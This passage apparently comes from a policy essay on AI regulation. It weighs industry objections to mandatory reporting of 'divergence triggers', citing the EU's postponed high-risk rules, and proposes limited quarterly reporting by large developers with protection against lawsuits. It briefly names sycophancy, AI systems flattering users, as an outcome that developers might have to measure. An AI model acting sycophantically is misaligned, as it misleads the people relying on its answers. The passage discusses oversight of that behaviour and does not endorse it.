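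The industry's best evidence is that the EU postponed its high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Lawmakers acknowledged that the resulting burden was heavier than they had expected. Divergence triggers have no technical standards, so companies could reasonably object to fines for failing to measure sycophancy before anyone had agreed on how to measure it.

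These objections are strong against a duty to report every decline in every use, but weaker against a rule that requires only large companies to report a short list of comparisons, using published methods, in quarterly tables. Large developers already run experiments before most launches, so much of the added cost would come from keeping holdouts for longer and measuring outcomes that do not affect revenue. The risk of lawsuits is harder to dismiss. A legislature could reduce it by barring courts from treating a report as proof of fault, while letting injured people prove their case with other evidence.
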